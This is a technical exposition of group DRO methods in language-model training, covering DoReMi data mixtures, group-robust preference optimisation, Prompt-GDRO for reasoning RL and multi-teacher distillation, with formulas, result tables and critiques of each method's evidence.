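In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. The collection combines many sources, called domains, and someone has to decide how much of each to include. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to choose these proportions for The Pile, a public collection with 22 domains that include web pages, Wikipedia and scientific papers. Their method has three steps:

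1. Train a small reference model, with 280 million parameters, on the default mixture.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size with group DRO, using its excess loss over the reference model as the group loss.
3. Average the group weights over all training steps, and train a large model in the ordinary way on text mixed in those proportions.

Using the excess loss keeps the algorithm from upweighting domains merely because they are hard to predict, as explained earlier. In the second step, every batch contains roughly equal amounts of each domain. For each token, the algorithm subtracts the reference model's loss from the proxy's and replaces negative results with zero. It then averages these values within each domain, applies the exponentiated-gradient update, and blends the new weights with equal weights, which make up 0.1% of the mixture.

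Xie and colleagues clip the excess at zero because the update they adopted is designed for non-negative losses. They clip each token before averaging, so a domain can gain weight when the two models' losses differ on individual tokens, even if their average losses are equal. Suppose the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher than the reference model's on half of a domain's tokens and 0.5 lower on the other half. The average excess is zero, but the clipped average is 0.25.

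The resulting mixture raised the share of Pile-CC, a set of web pages, from 11% to 61% and cut the share of scientific papers on ArXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on this mixture scored 6.5 points higher on average across five language tasks than one trained on the default mixture. It reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation needed for the large one.

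The table shows log-perplexity, the average loss per token. The 8B model used a mixture from a 280M proxy, and the smaller models used mixtures from proxies of their own size.

| Model | Worst domain | Average of domains | Domains better than with default mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, default mixture | 1.71 | 1.64 | none |
| 8B, DoReMi mixture | 1.46 | 1.40 | 22 of 22 |
| 280M, default mixture | 2.39 | 2.32 | none |
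| 280M, DoReMi mixture | 2.19 | 2.13 | 22 of 22 |
| 280M proxy (group DRO) | 2.33 | 2.27 | 19 of 22 |
| 1B, default mixture | 1.94 | 1.87 | none |
| 1B, DoReMi mixture | 1.92 | 1.83 | 19 of 22 |
| 1B proxy (group DRO) | 2.11 | 2.02 | 0 of 22 |

The 8B model improved even on the domains whose share of the training data fell. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable text and can learn little from very unpredictable text, and that extra text of medium difficulty helps on every domain.

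The proxy rows are the direct test of group DRO as a training method. At 280M parameters, the proxy was slightly better than a model trained in the ordinary way, but at 1B it was worse on all 22 domains. Xie and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from weighting the losses instead of changing how often each domain appears. The variance formula given earlier supports this. A batch has 512 examples, about 23 from each domain. With 61% of the weight on one domain, the weighted loss is only about as precise as an average over 60 examples drawn from the mixture given by the weights, whereas drawing the whole batch from that mixture would give the precision of all 512.

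The learned weights also depend on the proxy. A 1B proxy put the most extra weight on a different web collection. The 8B model trained on its mixture had a worst-domain log-perplexity of 1.58, which was better than with the default mixture but clearly worse than with the smaller proxy's mixture. On another dataset, with eight domains, the first run gave about the same accuracy as equal proportions. After a second run, with a reference model trained on the new mixture, accuracy matched that of proportions tuned directly on the test tasks.

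Thudi and Maddison later criticised group DRO methods for neural networks, including DoReMi, as heuristic, computationally demanding and unstable, and noted that balanced mixtures sometimes do better. Their experiments with language-model architectures used only synthetic sequences, so the results do not show which method would work best on The Pile.

Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, found that DoReMi's weights swing widely throughout training. They attribute this to noisy domain losses in pretraining, where the model usually sees each text only once. Averaging the weights smooths the final mixture, but they argue that the average may not stabilise until the model has trained on a large part of the collection. Xie and colleagues, however, found that most of the variation came early in a run, so how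 severe the problem is may depend on the setup.

The step size in DoReMi allows large changes in the domain weights. Xie and colleagues set η_q to 1 and did not tune it extensively. With this setting, if one domain's clipped excess loss is 0.1 higher than another's for 100 steps, the ratio of their weights changes by a factor of about 22,000, enough to raise a domain from the minimum weight to the level of a dominant one.

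Many later methods instead fit a formula to the results of small training runs and choose the mixture with the lowest predicted validation loss. Yuan and colleagues show that this can fail too, because the order of the domains' losses reversed when they used ten times as much data. Their method learns a probability distribution over mixtures and adjusts it to reduce validation loss. None of these methods specifically targets the worst domain, so the minimax goal is now largely absent from this line of work.

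### Group-robust preference optimisation

Preference training starts with pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which people prefer one answer, y_w, to the other, y_l. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with a fixed reference model π_ref. For a model π, let

h = log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)],

where all probabilities are conditional on the prompt. The DPO loss is −log σ(βh), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. Averaging this loss over all pairs favours the largest groups of people if groups disagree.

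In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) minimise the largest average preference loss of any group. They add the group's name or description to the prompt, so the model can answer the same question differently for different groups. This reduces the conflict between groups, but the user's group must be known when the model is in use.

The algorithm draws pairs as they occur in the data. If a pair comes from group g, the algorithm multiplies its loss by N/N_g, where N is the total number of pairs and N_g the number in that group. This corrects for group size on average. The group weights then follow the exponentiated-gradient update, so they depend on accumulated losses. Apart from the size correction, the gradient for one pair is

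−q_g β σ(−βh) [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)].

The bracket gives the direction that makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor σ(−βh) is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. It is 0.12 when βh = 2 and 0.88 when βh = −2, so ordinary DPO already takes a step about seven times as large on a pair with βh = −2. The step is also multiplied by the group weight q_g, which is larger if the group as a whole has had high losses.

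Ramesh and colleagues prove that the error falls at a rate of 1/√T when the loss is convex, which is the case if only the last layer is trained. As in the earlier proofs, the guarantee applies to the parameters averaged over training, but their algorithm returns the final parameters.

They also propose a mix of average and worst-group loss, controlled by a trade-off parameter. A simple form of such a mix is

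(1 − χ) × average loss + χ × worst-group loss,

with χ between 0 and 1. Each group then keeps at least 1 − χ times its share of the data as its weight. In the two-group example, χ = 1/3 gives θ = 0.4, the same compromise as the restricted weight set described earlier. Any χ above about 0.56 gives the full group DRO solution, θ = 0.6, so the mix does not always produce a gradual compromise.

The synthetic tests used two groups with different reward functions and 300 preference pairs. Ramesh and colleagues compared their method with ordinary preference training and with training that weights groups in inverse proportion to their size. They used DPO and identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the DPO loss with the squared error (h − 1/(2β))² to avoid pushing preference probabilities towards 0 or 1.

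The robust versions had the lowest worst-group loss, averaged over 20 runs. Their advantage over size-based weights was small when the groups differed only in size and larger when they also differed in difficulty. When groups are equal in size, size-based weighting is the same as ordinary training, so only the adaptive weights could help.

For their test with real people's answers, Ramesh and colleagues used the survey dataset GlobalOpinionQA and Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. The groups were Nigeria (572 examples), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). They first trained the model for one pass on the most popular answer in each country. They then made preference pairs from the most popular answer and a random alternative, and compared ordinary IPO with its group-robust version.

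Over five runs, the robust version had a lower worst-group loss, a higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap between the best and worst groups. It gave more weight to groups 2 and 5, which had been the worst before preference training began. If the numbers follow the order of the list, these are Egypt and Japan, and Japan has the most data. Rebalancing by group size would then have lowered Japan's weight, whereas the robust version raised it. But Ramesh and colleagues did not include such rebalancing in this comparison, so the robust version's gain over it is unknown.

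The training pairs also leave out disagreement within a country. If 55% of respondents choose one answer and 45% another, the first is always the preferred answer. The test therefore measures how well the model learns each country's most common answer, not the full range of opinions within the country.

Ramesh and colleagues state that their method has no significant advantage when the groups are balanced in size and similar in difficulty. They also warn that minimising the worst-group loss may reduce average performance too much, and they leave the choice of trade-off parameter to future work. The more recent *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) uses an adversary that chooses trade-offs between objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of choosing groups of people.

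### Prompt-GDRO and the loss in reasoning training

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning on problems whose answers a program can check. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and gives each one a reward r_j. The "group" in its name is this set of answers. GRPO then computes the advantage

A_j = (r_j − average reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards),

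and makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely.

In January 2026, Panaganti and colleagues combined GRPO with group DRO in Prompt-GDRO. The method sorts prompts into ten groups by current difficulty, measured by pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight sampled answers is correct. The groups cover success rates from 0–10% to 90–100%. A prompt moves to another group when the model's recent results on it change enough.

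For each group b, the algorithm keeps a smoothed loss S_b, which is 88% of the previous value plus 12% of the newest average loss. It multiplies the advantages in that group by exp(0.65 S_b), up to a maximum of 15. To help rare groups, it also divides each group's losses by that group's share of the batch. Because old losses count for less over time, the weights are closer to the softmax weights of the log-sum-exp surrogate than to weights based on accumulated losses.

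However, the loss behind these weights is a poor measure of difficulty. It is the negative of the GRPO objective, plus 0.001 times a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Before the model changes, the objective for each answer equals its advantage. If one of four answers is correct, with rewards of 1, −1, −1 and −1, the advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, which sum to zero. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero.

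Apart from the small penalty, the average loss on a prompt is therefore zero however many answers are correct. It can move away from zero if the algorithm takes several steps on the same answers, but it then reflects how much the probabilities of those answers have changed since sampling, not how often the model is right.

The reported weights fit this reading. They were concentrated on groups with pass@8 between 60% and 90%, and early in training they favoured prompts that were easier than the data average. A loss that measured failures would have put the most weight on the hardest group. Panaganti and colleagues interpret the pattern as a focus on problems that the model is ready to learn.

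Such a focus may be useful in itself. If a prompt has a pass@8 below 10% and the answers are independent, each answer is correct less than 1.4% of the time, so all four training answers are wrong at least about 95% of the time. When that happens, their advantages are zero, so multiplying them by a large weight has no effect.

In a small study on the MATH benchmark, worst-group pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer, was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. Panaganti and colleagues call this a toy study. Their main experiments report average performance on mathematics and science benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models:

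| Model | pass@8, GRPO | pass@8, Prompt-GDRO | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 55.7% | 4.9 | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.3% | 63.7% | 7.4 | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0% | 67.6% | 5.6 | 9.0% |

These scores come from each run's best checkpoint. Selecting checkpoints by score favours runs whose scores fluctuate more, so the gain could be smaller at a fixed stopping point. A companion method, which varies the number of answers per prompt but keeps the average at four, reached 56.1%, 62.3% and 67.8%, so similar gains are possible without reweighting the groups' losses. The table also does not show that any worst group improved.

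Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, note that GRPO's objective can be zero both when the model fails completely and when it succeeds completely, so they set the weights by each task's average reward instead of its loss. When they optimised strictly for the worst task, nearly all the weight went to one task, then shifted abruptly when another task became worse. Countdown, a number puzzle, received almost no weight for long periods.

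They fixed this by also accounting for how much each task had recently improved. Their sampler replaces prompts whose advantages are all zero, so that each task's share of the useful prompts matches its weight. Without this step, a difficult task can have a large weight but contribute few gradients. In experiments with three and nine tasks, worst-task accuracy was 16 to 28 points higher than with GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO, a GRPO variant that discards prompts with no gradient. The smaller gain over DAPO suggests that removing such prompts accounts for much of the improvement over GRPO.

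### Diagnosing group DRO in distillation

Distillation trains a student model to imitate one or more teachers. In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a student with three billion parameters using separate teachers for mathematics, code and instruction following. The student writes an answer, and the teacher for that domain supplies next-token probabilities at each position. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the student's and teacher's probabilities over the student's 16 most likely tokens.

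Chen and colleagues first tried plain group DRO with the three domains as groups. They divided each domain's loss by its level early in training and used an exponentiated-gradient step size of 0.03. They found three problems in a run of about 150 steps.

The worst domain changed 52 times in 145 steps, about once every three steps. Excluding loss spikes, the gap between the two worst domains was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise on 54% of steps, so the algorithm was often reacting to noise.

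A burst in the code loss had a larger effect. Within a dozen steps, the loss rose to about 30 times its typical level, and code's weight rose from 0.30 to 0.56. The weight stayed high until the end of the run, even though code was no longer the worst domain.

This happens because the weights depend on accumulated losses. Raising a weight from 0.30 to 0.56 multiplies its ratio to the other weights by about 3. With a step size of 0.03, this takes an extra accumulated loss of about 36 times the initial level. If the other domains' losses later exceed code's by 0.2 times that level, undoing the change takes about 180 steps, which is longer than the whole run.

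At this step size, if each domain's loss has independent noise with a standard deviation of half the initial level, the log ratio of two weights typically shifts by about 0.26 over 145 steps. The code burst shifted it by about 1.1. Frequent changes in which domain is worst therefore matter less than a single long burst, unless the noise is much larger.

The third problem was the choice of loss. When the loss was the raw divergence, all the weight eventually went to code, although instruction following had worsened most from its own best level. Dividing by the initial loss corrects for differences in scale between teachers, but a domain that improves greatly and then deteriorates can still have a lower relative loss than one that has barely improved.

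### The three repairs and their effects

Chen and colleagues built a method with one fix for each problem. It starts from a base allocation that favours domains whose remaining loss is large and falling quickly. The scores for this allocation pass through a softmax, which the first fix flattens when the scores are within four standard errors of zero.

Without this noise floor, the method scales the leading score to the same value however small its lead. If the other two scores are near zero, the leading domain gets 65% of the prompts and the other two get 17.5% each. A tiny change can therefore move almost half the prompts from one domain to another. When Chen and colleagues replayed the rules on recorded losses, differences below one standard deviation produced shares from 15% to 65% without the noise floor and from 17% to 40% with it.

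The second repair limits spikes by clipping each new loss to between 0.61 and 1.65 times the median of the five previous observations. Chen and colleagues inserted a one-step spike of 64 times the normal loss into the recorded data. Forty steps later, the shares were still off by 0.027 without clipping and by 0.002 with it.

However, the clipping would not have removed the original code burst, which lasted about a dozen steps, because the median catches up with a lasting change after about three. The burst has no permanent effect because the method recalculates the allocation from recent losses at each update instead of multiplying the old weights. Chen and colleagues accept that the method treats a sustained burst as a real change, with a bounded effect that fades afterwards.

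The third repair compares each domain's smoothed loss ℓ_d with its lowest value so far, ℓ*_d. The excess is log(ℓ_d/ℓ*_d), capped at log 2. The method multiplies each domain's base share by the exponential of its excess, then renormalises, subject to minimum shares. One domain can gain at most a factor of two relative to another before the minimum shares apply. In the replay, the share of the domain that had worsened most rose from 0.28 to 0.38.

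This reference level is easier to obtain than the best attainable loss, but it only helps when the student gets worse in a domain. If the student never makes progress in a domain, its current loss there stays close to its lowest loss, and the excess is near zero. The repaired method would then give no extra weight to the domain that needs it most.

The table compares the student's benchmark accuracy with the teachers'. "Progress-based" is D³-MOPD, an earlier method that favours domains where the student is learning fastest. AIME is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and the last two rows test instruction following.

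| Benchmark | Teacher | Fixed mixture | Progress-based | Plain group DRO | Repaired method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 24.4% | 23.3% | 24.8% | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 24.3% | 23.3% | 24.9% | 24.7% | 26.1% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 23.0% | 21.4% | 22.9% | 23.4% | 23.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 21.9% | 21.3% | 22.3% | 22.1% | 23.0% |
| IFEval | 73.6% | 72.4% | 74.2% | 74.0% | 74.7% |
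| IFBench | 22.5% | 21.0% | 23.4% | 23.4% | 23.1% |

Plain group DRO beat the fixed mixture on all six benchmarks, even though its weights were unstable. But it drew 40% of its prompts from mathematics and 40% from code, compared with about 21% and 27% for the fixed mixture. These larger shares may explain part of its gain on those subjects, but not its gain on instruction following.

The repaired method beat plain group DRO on five of the six benchmarks, and its average over all six was 1.0 point higher. It also changes how often each domain appears, whereas plain group DRO weights the losses. As with the DoReMi proxy, this difference may explain part of the gap.

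The student's scores are averages over three runs. Chen and colleagues evaluated four checkpoints per run on these same benchmarks and kept the one with the best overall score, so the figures are somewhat optimistic for every trained method. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so the gain of 2.9 points on AIME 2024 amounts to less than one problem. The small variation between runs does not include the uncertainty from testing on so few problems.

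Removing one repair at a time gives a rough estimate of each one's effect. Average accuracy over the six benchmarks was 32.9% with all three repairs, 32.3% without the noise floor and 32.6% without clipping. It was still 32.9% without the third repair, which contains the worst-case adjustment, because a 1.0-point gain on IFEval offset slight losses on the other five benchmarks. Each test was a single run, so the results don't rule out a small benefit from the third repair. But most of the measured improvement seems to come from steadier allocation rather than from protecting the worst domain.

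### Comparing the four uses

| Use | Groups | Loss that drives the weights | Worst-group performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | Sources of text | Clipped excess over a reference model | Measured: log-perplexity fell from 1.71 to 1.46 at 8B |
| Group-robust preference optimisation | Countries in the survey test | Preference loss, accumulated | Measured: better loss and accuracy than ordinary IPO |
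| Prompt-GDRO | Prompts of similar current difficulty | Smoothed GRPO loss with a small penalty | Measured only in the MATH study, where accuracy rose from 33.9% to 39.6% |
| Distillation with plain group DRO | Teachers' domains | Divergence relative to its initial level, accumulated | No worst-domain score, but separate results for each domain |

Only the preference experiments test group DRO in its original form and show a worst-group gain for the model trained with it. In DoReMi, the large model benefits from the proxy's domain weights but trains on an ordinary average loss. The minimax guarantee therefore does not apply to the large model, although its worst-domain performance did improve.

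Prompt-GDRO departs further from the original objective because its groups are not fixed. A group for prompts with a pass@8 below 10% can never have a much higher success rate, since prompts leave it as the model improves. The group shrinks instead, and a maximum over group losses does not measure this progress. The worst-task accuracies that Ramesh and colleagues report in *Multi-Task GRPO* are easier to interpret because the tasks are fixed.

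One way to compare domains in distillation is to subtract each teacher's accuracy from the student's and average the two benchmarks in each domain. Raw accuracies cannot identify the worst domain, because 74% on IFEval and 23% on LiveCodeBench measure different things. By this measure, the student's worst domain was 1.3 points below its teacher with the fixed mixture, 0.1 below with plain group DRO, 0.1 above with the progress-based method and 0.9 above with the repaired method. Without the worst-case adjustment, the repaired method's worst domain was still 0.8 points above its teacher, so the adjustment made little difference to the worst-domain result, which it was designed to improve.
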